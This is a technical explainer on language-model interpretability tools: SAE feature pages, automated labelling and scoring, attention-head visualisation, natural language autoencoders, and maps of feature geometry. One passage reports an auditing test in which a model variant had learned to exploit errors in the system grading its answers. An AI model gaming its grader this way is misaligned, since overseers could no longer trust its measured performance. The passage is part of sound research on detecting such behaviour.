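Latent 6,548 belongs to a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, which Google trained on the residual stream after layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. The latent's page on Neuronpedia uses 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Its activation density is 0.384%, so it fired on roughly 18,000 of those tokens. About 78 of the SAE's latents are active per token, which gives an average density of 0.48%, so latent 6,548 has a fairly typical density.

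The page has three labels from three language models: "references to density in various contexts", "density" and "density of things". The output tokens fit these labels. Six of the ten tokens that the latent raises most are forms of the same word, including "densities", "DENSITY" and the Spanish "denso". The other four are "Denny" and three versions of "pack". All ten have values between 0.77 and 0.84.

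The other end of the list has "reaper", "Copernicus" and "Pipes", with values down to −0.68 and no obvious connection to density or to each other. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so some will probably have fairly large values for any direction by chance, and a value of 0.8 is weak evidence for any single token. The list is convincing because so many of its entries share a meaning. The nine layers after layer 16 may change the latent's effect considerably.

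Latent 16,150 of a transcoder for layer 25, the model's last, is harder to name. Its Neuronpedia page gives an activation density of 5.883%, more than twenty times the average for that transcoder. Its two labels are "hyperlinks to data files and image labels and captions" and "code/website content". Most of the tokens it raises are closing brackets and similar code symbols, with values up to 0.49. The tokens it lowers are mostly plural nouns, such as "camels", "heretics" and "thrones", with values down to −0.74. Neither label covers these nouns, although no later layer could reverse the latent's effect on them.

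The size of the text sample also affects how much a page can show. A newer Neuronpedia page, for a latent in Gemma 3 27B, uses 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens, or about 100 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about 100 examples in this sample, but only about five in the sample for latent 6,548.

The kind of text sampled also matters. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature's page may therefore be empty only because the sample lacked the right kind of text.

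### From Anthropic's interface to Neuronpedia

Anthropic designed pages like these in 2023 for a dictionary it had trained on a one-layer model. Callum McDougall then wrote an open-source version called sae_vis. *SAEDashboard* began as a fork of sae_vis and works with any SAE in the SAELens library and with cross-layer transcoders, one layer at a time.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of data. A table with a value for each of 16,384 latents on 4.7 million tokens would have 77 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. *SAEDashboard* therefore processes the latents in batches, 64 at a time in its example script. The script first rescales every decoder column to length 1, which makes activation values comparable between latents.

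Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Its creator, Johnny Lin, first tried to collect labels through an online game. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he dropped the game to focus on serving researchers. In March 2025 he released the code, so anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries.

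Neuronpedia now offers search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors, and holds over five terabytes of activations, labels and metadata. In March 2025, Lin counted more than 60 million latents, features and concepts in four terabytes. The newer count is probably lower because it covers only searchable items.

Users can search for labels with a particular meaning, or enter text to find the latents it activates most. On a feature page, they can quickly test a label by typing a new sentence and watching the latent's value on each token. They can also steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. Other functions trace which latents contributed to an output, give programs access to the data and, since August 2026, run models through a library called interp-engine. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask users who need many latents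 to download the exported files rather than request latents one by one.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Nobody can read millions of feature pages, so language models write most of the labels. Paulo and colleagues built Delphi, an open-source pipeline for this. For each latent, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, marks the active tokens and lists how strongly the latent fires on each. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then writes a short description of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of this step at $200 per million latents.

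To score a label, the software gives it to a language model that has no other information about the latent and checks how well the model predicts where the latent fires. OpenAI researchers introduced one such method, simulation, in 2023 for GPT-2's neurons. The model predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually apply it only to passages where the latent is active.

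Paulo and colleagues use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the scorer is given five passages at a time and predicts which activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marks are on the right ones. In their main tests, half of the passages don't activate the latent, and the rest come in equal numbers from each tenth of its activation distribution. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the active passages are closer to the label than the inactive ones, without prompting a language model.

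The table converts their cost estimates, which assume 100 passages and 2024 prices, into costs per latent.

| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fuzzing | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents |
| Simulation, token by token | 18.7 cents | $2.19 |

Embedding scoring uses a separate small model and costs about 0.05 cents per latent. The faster form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of closed models generally don't release.

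Other published costs vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, or 9 cents each, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them by both detection and fuzzing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of the Delphi method at about $1,300 for 1.5 million latents, or less than a tenth of a cent each. By the estimates in the table, detection alone would cost about $8,800 for that many latents, so the lower figure presumably assumes far fewer test passages.

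In a test on more than 500 latents, Paulo and colleagues found a median accuracy of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

A label's score is only meaningful together with its test set. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, tests each label on 14 passages. Two are the latent's strongest examples, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. Random passages rarely activate a sparse latent, so a scorer that always predicted no activation would be right on about 10 of the 14, or 71%, compared with 50% on a balanced test set.

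Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, which fires on phrases such as "is needed", has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer can easily tell that the marked words fit it. But nearly every passage contains such a verb, so the label hardly helps the scorer pick out the passages in which the latent fires, and it scores 0.43 on detection.

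### Labels from the strongest examples

The latent for density fired on about 18,000 tokens. A panel of its 20 strongest examples would show about one in 900 of those tokens, and a language model that reads only those 20 gets no information about the rest.

Paulo and colleagues show the effect with a latent whose strongest examples are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Llama wrote a label about buffers in construction, chemistry and computing when the prompt included only these examples. When the prompt also included weaker examples, Llama added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93. A reader of the narrow label would think the latent represents a concept, but it seems to respond at least partly to the letters "buff".

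Across the tested latents, labels written from the strongest examples scored worse on average than labels written from the whole activation distribution. They were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially in the lower activation ranges. A test that uses only strong examples can't detect this problem, because it leaves out the weaker activations that these labels tend to miss.

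Sampling examples more widely doesn't always improve the label. For a latent about food, the strongest examples produced a clear label that scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole distribution produced a vague label about prepositions and words for quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. The weak activations may have been interference, or the language model that wrote the label may have missed the pattern. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so the weaker examples are worth reading directly.

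Labels are also least reliable for latents with overlapping directions. Random inactive passages are an easy test because almost any label about buffers will exclude a text about football. A harder test would take the inactive passages from latents with similar decoder columns. Paulo and colleagues suggest this and cite earlier work in which many labels couldn't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. Similar labels on two latents with overlapping directions are therefore weak evidence that the latents have the same meaning.

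Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a latent that the older method had labelled "citation numbers". In its strongest examples, the token after the activation peak was always "8". The new method includes those following tokens in its prompt and produced the label "say 8". The prompt also includes the output tokens that the latent raises most. For this latent, they were unrelated to 8, but for another they were all cities, where the older label had been a mixture of places, politics and code.

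Paulo and colleagues test such labels by intervention. They strengthen a latent while the model writes and measure how much more likely the scorer finds the label after reading the new text. Strong interventions can force a model to repeat one word, which would make any latent easy to describe, so they compare only interventions of equal strength. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score doesn't always mean the latent is meaningless.

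### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, called the query, it scores the tokens up to that point, called the keys, and copies information from those with the highest scores. A page for a head therefore has to display pairs of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for this and released in May 2026.

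A user starts with a scatter plot of all the attention heads in a model, whose axes can be properties such as the layer or how often a head copies from an earlier repetition. Selecting a head opens a set of example texts, and hovering over a token shows which tokens the head attends to from that position. Another view shows a principal component analysis of the head's internal activations. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have several unrelated behaviours.

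The attribution view connects heads to dictionaries. Let h be the activation at the query and h′ the activation at the key. The head multiplies them by its matrices W_Q and W_K, and the attention score is proportional to ⟨W_Q h, W_K h′⟩. Replacing both activations with their dictionary reconstructions splits the score into a sum, leaving aside constant offsets and reconstruction error. Latent i at the query and latent j at the key contribute

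zᵢ z′ⱼ ⟨W_Q vᵢ, W_K vⱼ⟩

This formula uses the overlap between projected directions, which can differ greatly from the overlap in the residual stream. In one head of Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found latents that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together after the key projection. All of them marked some piece of text as the relevant one, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. An ordinary Gram matrix would not show this relationship.

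Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. These three behaviours form separate clusters in the principal component view. The examples didn't reveal that the head responds strongly only to years up to 1986, which the researchers found by trying each year in turn.

This head is polysemantic, but that doesn't show it is in superposition. A neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write along many directions, so it can keep its behaviours distinct without other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head is in superposition. They suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, each hard to interpret alone, but they have no confirmed example in a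 real language model. Superposition among heads does occur in small artificial models, though it isn't clear that these models resemble real ones.

The public release contains the display and a specification for the software behind it, which users have to implement for their own models. Unlike Anthropic's version, it doesn't support typing in new text or ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Anthropic also hosts demonstrations for every head of Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Haiku 3.5.

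### Whole activations in text

Natural language autoencoders describe an entire activation without first splitting it into latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small reconstruction error.

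The quality measure is the R² of the reconstruction, which reaches 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude versions. This measure does not require the text to be true or even readable. To prevent gibberish, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote, and the later descriptions keep the style of those summaries. To check for a hidden code between the two copies, they also tried paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Either change reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

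In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. When the difference was added strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were incoherent.

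The descriptions also contain many false statements. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers checked only claims about the input text, where the truth is known, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

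Still, natural language autoencoders were more useful than SAEs in an auditing test where AI agents had to discover why a variant of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The variant had learned to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause without access to the training data. SAE latents pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but didn't reliably help the agents find the cause.

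The approach has a basic limitation for studying superposition because a paragraph of text has no directions or overlaps to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal the geometry of representations. The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts beyond about 10,000 tokens.

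The verbalizer may be able to label latents without anyone choosing examples. Lin and Chanin gave it an SAE latent's vector instead of an activation, and it sometimes produced a description that matched the examples that activated the latent most strongly. They call the trial very unscientific and don't know why it works. They also tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn an existing label into a vector, but this vector almost always had very low similarity to the latent's own vector.

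## Maps of many feature directions

A feature page covers one latent, but a dictionary may have a million. To see how latents relate to each other, researchers plot each one as a dot in a plane, so that latents with similar decoder columns are close together, and use the labels to name regions of the map. In Gemma 2 2B, a decoder column for the residual stream has 2,304 entries, which the software has to reduce to two coordinates. The usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP, and they lose different information.

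### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the flat plane along which the decoder columns vary most. The software averages all n columns and subtracts this average, v̄, from each of them. It then computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)(vᵢ − v̄)ᵀ, summed over all n latents

and takes its top two eigenvectors, u₁ and u₂, which are the perpendicular directions with the most variance. Latent i appears at the point

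(⟨u₁, vᵢ − v̄⟩, ⟨u₂, vᵢ − v̄⟩)

PCA projection can shorten the distance between two latents but never lengthen it. Latents that are far apart on a PCA plot are therefore far apart in the full space, but those that appear close together may still differ a great deal in the dimensions that the plot leaves out.

The fraction of variance that the two axes retain measures how serious this is. It is 100% for the pentagon, whose five directions already lie in a plane, but less than 0.1% for 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. In the second case, the variance is also the same along every axis within the cloud, so PCA's choice of plane is arbitrary.

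### Why a plane is too small

Mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all √2 apart. A two-dimensional map can keep these distances equal for at most three vectors, and n vectors need n − 1 dimensions. Feature directions in superposition are not exactly perpendicular, but a map of many of them has almost the same problem. If every cosine similarity lies between −0.03 and 0.03, the distances all lie between 1.39 and 1.44.

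A flat map must badly distort the distances between feature directions. If a map of n dots is scaled so that the two closest are 1 apart, discs of diameter 1 centered on the dots can't overlap, so together they cover n times the area of one disc. No shape of a given diameter has more area than a disc, so the region they cover must be at least √n across, which puts the two most distant dots at least √n − 1 apart. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, that is 255. Distances that differed by about 3% in the layer therefore differ by a factor of at least 255 on the map, whichever method is used.

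### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) gives up on most distances and tries to keep each latent's nearest neighbours. It starts by finding the k latents closest to latent i, usually by cosine distance, dᵢⱼ = 1 − ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. Each of these neighbours gets a weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/sᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the very closest one. The software sets the scale sᵢ separately for each latent so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. It then merges the weights wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ into one, which gives a network of weighted links. Finally it places the dots in the plane and moves them in many small steps, pulling linked dots together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

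This procedure usually keeps a tight group of latents together. The size of a cluster and the distance between clusters are much less meaningful, because most pairs of latents have no link and the layout only keeps them from overlapping.

UMAP always gives a latent's closest neighbour a weight of 1, whether their cosine similarity is 0.9 or 0.1, so a latent with no closely similar latents is still pulled towards another one. UMAP also discards negative overlaps. Opposite directions have a cosine distance of 2 and perpendicular ones a distance of 1, but neither pair will be among the nearest neighbours in a large dictionary, so both count as unrelated. A UMAP plot would therefore not reveal the opposite pairs that were the first sign of superposition in the toy model.

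### Ball mapper and the SAE Semantic Explorer

One way to address these distortions is to draw fewer latents and record how close they are to each other without using a projection. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the SAE Semantic Explorer, which does both. The tool works on Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 65,000 latents in each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total.

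The user starts from one of two word lists instead of the whole dictionary of latents. One list, THINGSplus, has 1,448 concepts that people sorted into 53 categories such as food and mammals. The other has 1,683 academic terms from eight disciplines, compiled with help from a language model. For each word, the tool searches Neuronpedia for latents with similar labels. Neuronpedia compares text embeddings of the word and the labels, and by default the tool keeps every latent with a cosine similarity above 0.5. It then shows the retrieved latents of one layer in two linked views, a UMAP plot and a ball mapper graph.

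Ball mapper works in the original space. It picks a latent, groups all latents within a radius ε of it into a ball, then picks another latent that no ball covers, and continues until every latent is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a latent. The nodes' positions on the screen don't affect the links. The tool either places each node at the average UMAP position of its members or spreads the nodes out for legibility.

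The radius largely determines what the graph looks like. The tool computes all pairwise cosine distances and sets the initial radius at the elbow of their distribution, the point where the curve bends most sharply. It then repeatedly multiplies the radius by 0.9 until no node has more than five members, a limit the user can change.

The pentagon shows how this choice can affect the graph. Neighbouring directions have a cosine distance of 0.69 and the other pairs 1.81. With a radius of 0.7, the ball around w₁ contains w₅, w₁ and w₂, and the ball around w₃ contains w₂, w₃ and w₄. The graph then has two linked nodes, and the ring has disappeared. The ball around w₁ also groups w₂ with w₅, although they point largely away from each other, because members only have to be close to the centre. With a radius of 0.6, the graph has five separate nodes. If all the directions are nearly perpendicular,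 no radius is useful, because every distance is close to 1 and the latents end up either all separate or all in the same ball.

Real dictionaries contain groups of latents that lie close together, and the ball mapper graph and the UMAP plot can show these groups differently. In one example, three latents about music albums share a ball mapper node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot separates them. The quickest way to catch this kind of error is to click on a dot, which highlights its three nearest neighbours in the original space.

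Yan and colleagues also report that latents for food and for electronic devices are mixed together in layer 0 and mostly separate by layer 25. One node, where the food and animal categories meet, contains sugar, honey and bee. In the UMAP plots, the THINGSplus latents form one dense cluster in early layers, split into two in the middle and merge again later. The researchers interpret this as general representations becoming specialized and then integrated. Ball mapper instead shows many small clusters in the middle layers. The two-cluster stage is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation because each layer has its own UMAP layout and UMAP preserves gaps between clusters least well.

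All of this evidence comes from worked cases, and Yan and colleagues report no user study. They say the main limitation is the quality of the automatic labels. A wrong label keeps a latent off the map, so an area between two categories may be empty only because the search missed the latents that belong there.

### Maps of descriptions

Some polished maps arrange latents by the meaning of their labels rather than by their feature directions. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) converts each latent's label into a text embedding with 3,072 entries and runs UMAP on those embeddings, with 15 neighbours per latent. Two latents with the same label appear in the same place even if their decoder columns are perpendicular. Such a map can help readers find latents in the dictionary by topic, but it doesn't show how much their directions overlap.

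ConceptViz is a well-developed index of latents. The user enters a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording. The system compares the query with the labels of 16,384 latents in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches they contain. It then draws a map of the chosen layer's latents, grouped into 10, 30 or 90 named clusters depending on the zoom. The user can test a latent on new text or steer the model with it.

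For each latent, ConceptViz also ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the latent and by how well they match its label, then plots one ranking against the other. Texts far from the diagonal suggest a bad label. One user examined a latent labelled as referring to plants and found a strongly activating text about a factory. The latent apparently responds to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation.

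Twelve computer science students tried the system. All had worked on language models before, and three had experience with explainability. Each spent 20 minutes learning the tool, 20 minutes looking for the latent most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 minutes exploring freely. Average ratings on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and ease of learning was rated lowest. The ratings are opinions from people who had just had a guided introduction, and the study didn't compare the system with another tool, so it doesn't show that the map helps anyone find the right latent sooner than a plain text search would. One participant said the map sometimes separated relevant and irrelevant latents poorly.

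Newer systems mostly address crowding. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) introduces Concept Explorer, which draws several maps of the same dictionary at different levels of detail. The tool takes random walks along the links of the UMAP network and keeps the most visited latents as landmarks for a coarser map. Users can select a landmark to see the latents around it. The paper demonstrates the tool on 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2, using labels that GPT-5 mini wrote from each latent's 16 strongest examples. It presents one use case and no user study.

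Marcílio-Jr and Eler suggest looking for rare concepts among landmarks with few latents around them. But this map also consists of label embeddings, so a small region means few labels are alike and doesn't show how often the latents are active. Another 2026 tool, SAEfarer, is for models that sort texts into classes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a way to guide users to the latents of most interest.

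### Circles of days and months

The maps described so far assign one direction to each feature, but some features may need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts. The angle of a point on a circle qualifies because it takes two coordinates that vary together. Latitude and longitude don't qualify because they are roughly independent, so each can be its own feature. Dog breeds don't qualify either, because only one is active at a time and each can have its own direction.

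An SAE can only describe such a circle with several latents, and Engels and colleagues used this to search for them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. For GPT-2 small, this gave 1,000 clusters.
2. For each token, rebuild the activation using only the latents in one cluster C, as Σ zᵢvᵢ summed over the latents in C. Skip tokens on which none of them fires.
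3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and plot them.

Each dot in this plot is a token, whereas each dot on the earlier maps was a latent. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the plots for three clusters show the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appears on the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active overall, so the full shape is closer to a cone, and a reader who plotted only the first two components could miss the circle.

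Engels and colleagues rank clusters automatically by combining two measures. For the first, they rotate each two-dimensional cloud of points through 1,000 angles, estimate how strongly the two axes depend on each other at each angle, and take the lowest value. This value is high only if no rotation makes the axes independent. The second measure is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band, and a large share would indicate a simpler feature. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined score.

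Few other clusters had a recognizable shape. Among roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, only those for days of the week and months clearly stood out. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them. Inspecting two-dimensional plots one at a time also favours shapes that people can recognize in two dimensions.

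A circle on a plot doesn't establish that the model uses the circle. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, although it has the circle too. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle contains most of the information the model needs for this task.

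### Seven points or a continuous ring

Drawing a curve through the dots for the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states.

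Researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activation around it at constant speed in layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier work had found that activations which occur in normal use tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, and this experiment found seven such regions, one around each day. When they repeated the movement in layer 28, close to the output, the output changed much more smoothly, which may explain why an earlier study had reported a continuous ring.

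Then they looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. Clock times shifted the days around the ring in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts where the answer is an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation inwards, towards the centre, rather than into the gaps.

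For tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in the name of a day, the dots for each day were scattered so widely that they seemed to fill the ring. Gupta and colleagues made six more versions of each excerpt by swapping in the other days, then subtracted the average over all seven versions. This removed the shift that the context had caused in all seven days alike. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and seven clusters appeared. Anyone plotting activations from varied text can make the same correction before concluding that a smear of dots is a continuum.

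Gupta and colleagues point out that this result may not extend to colour or other continuous quantities, because days are discrete. They also found that the output scores for the names of the days account for some but not all of the step pattern.

### Dictionaries of planes and subspaces

How a curved feature looks on a map of latents depends on how the dictionary represents it. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains the curve, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of the curve (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*). In the first case, the latents' decoder columns may be perpendicular, so a search by cosine similarity could miss the feature. In the second, neighbouring latents have similar decoder columns, so both UMAP and the clustering of Engels and colleagues should find them.

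Sparsity can increase the number of latents needed to represent one feature. Suppose a feature takes every position on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent may be active at a time. With N decoder columns spaced evenly around the circle, the worst error is sin(π/N), so keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires 32 latents, and 0.01 requires 315. If two latents may be active together, three columns 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version in which the number of latents grows faster the more dimensions the feature has.

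They also show that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when a few would suffice. Two perpendicular latents can represent a point halfway between them, but their values add up to 1.41. A single latent pointing at it needs a value of only 1, so the penalty is smaller. The proof doesn't cover TopK or other sparsity rules without that penalty.

SASA gives each dictionary unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. Its version for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six decoder columns. On each token, the 20 groups with the largest activations stay on, and all six values within a group can vary freely. An extra penalty discourages groups from using unnecessary dimensions.

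The table compares SASA with three SAE designs that have the same number of decoder columns. The middle column gives the best result among the three SAE designs.

| Measure on GPT-2 small | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption on the first-letter test (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Identifying which member of a family, such as which weekday, is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
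| Share of the model's prediction quality that survives reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The main advantage for plotting is that a ring can appear within a single group. In Mistral 7B, one group contains all twelve months in calendar order, so the user can run PCA on that group's values without assembling a cluster first. Descriptions may score lower because one short label has to cover everything a group does. One GPT-2 group, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the plot. The designer fixes the maximum size of a group before training, so features may share a group simply because it had room for them.

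### Whether this geometry is part of superposition

Maps of feature directions group related latents together and place the months in order. Researchers disagree about what these arrangements mean for the superposition hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis holds that directions overlap only because the layer has fewer dimensions than features, so any nearly perpendicular arrangement would work equally well and a map should look random. Critics conclude that a complete list of features, with perfect labels and activations, would still omit where each direction lies, which the model has also learned.

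Defenders reply that feature directions can be arranged sensibly even when a layer has fewer dimensions than features. Overlap may be useful when features often occur together, as Prieto and colleagues found with their circle of months, and the Gram matrix determines the arrangement up to a rotation. On this view, the geometry follows from superposition once the correlations between features are known. Critics answer that all the interesting structure is then in the correlations, which themselves need to be explained.

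Engels and colleagues keep the sum of sparse features but replace each direction wᵢ with a matrix whose columns span the feature's subspace, and they require these subspaces to be nearly perpendicular to each other. They describe this as a stricter version of the original hypothesis, since a feature with several dimensions can always be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones.

Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition doesn't specify which directions overlap, so it allows the months to be arranged in order but doesn't predict it. The dispute does affect how one counts features. If a dictionary covers the circle of months with twelve evenly spaced latents, the twelve directions share two dimensions, and neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87. A tool that treats every latent as a separate feature would report severe crowding, although the layer may contain a single two-dimensional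 feature with no interference.

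## Measuring the overlap between directions

The cosine similarity of two latents' decoder columns, taken in the layer's full space, directly measures their overlap. A map can place the latents side by side without showing the size of that overlap. The square of the cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.14 means a share of 2%, 0.5 means 25% and 0.95 means 90%.

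The software gets all the cosines at once by scaling every column of the decoder matrix V to length 1 and computing VᵀV, the dictionary's Gram matrix. A heatmap of this matrix is readable for the 20 features of a toy model, but for a dictionary with 65,536 latents it would have to be 65,536 pixels wide at one pixel per latent. Researchers can plot a histogram of the off-diagonal entries instead.

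### Cosines that arise by chance

The histogram needs a baseline because unrelated directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. The simplest baseline is a set of n random directions drawn uniformly from all directions in the layer. The cosine between two such directions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the layer's width, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. In Gemma 2 2B, m = 2,304, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021.

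A dictionary with n = 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion pairs, so rare values also occur. In a random dictionary of this size, about 35 million pairs have a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value, and about 3,000 have one above 0.1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard inequality that also covers the most extreme pair. The expected number of pairs with an absolute cosine above μ is at most

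n² · exp(−mμ²/2)

This falls below one at μ ≈ 0.14, which is therefore roughly the largest cosine to expect by chance.

A cosine of 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations from zero, which would be striking for a pair chosen in advance. But someone who finds such a pair by searching the whole dictionary learns very little, since chance alone produces thousands of them. A cosine of 0.2 would be striking even when found by searching, because by the same formula, fewer than one random dictionary in 20 billion would contain such a pair.

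The vertical axis should be logarithmic, because 3,000 pairs out of 2.1 billion are invisible on a linear one. Close pairs are easier to see in a second histogram, which plots each latent's highest cosine with any other latent. In the random dictionary, these values cluster around 0.09.

The baseline assumes that the dictionary uses all 2,304 dimensions equally. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE's decoder columns tend to point along the high-variance directions. If the columns were random but confined to 500 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.045, more than twice the baseline, even if no two latents were specially related. A stricter baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the decoder columns.

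### The Welch bound

Random directions show what happens without any arrangement. The Welch bound concerns the best possible arrangement. For any n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m,

largest |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The bound follows from the minimum total overlap used for the pentagon, n(n − m)/m. Dividing this total by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the smallest possible mean squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine can't be below the mean. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, at least one pair must therefore have an absolute cosine of about 0.020 or more.

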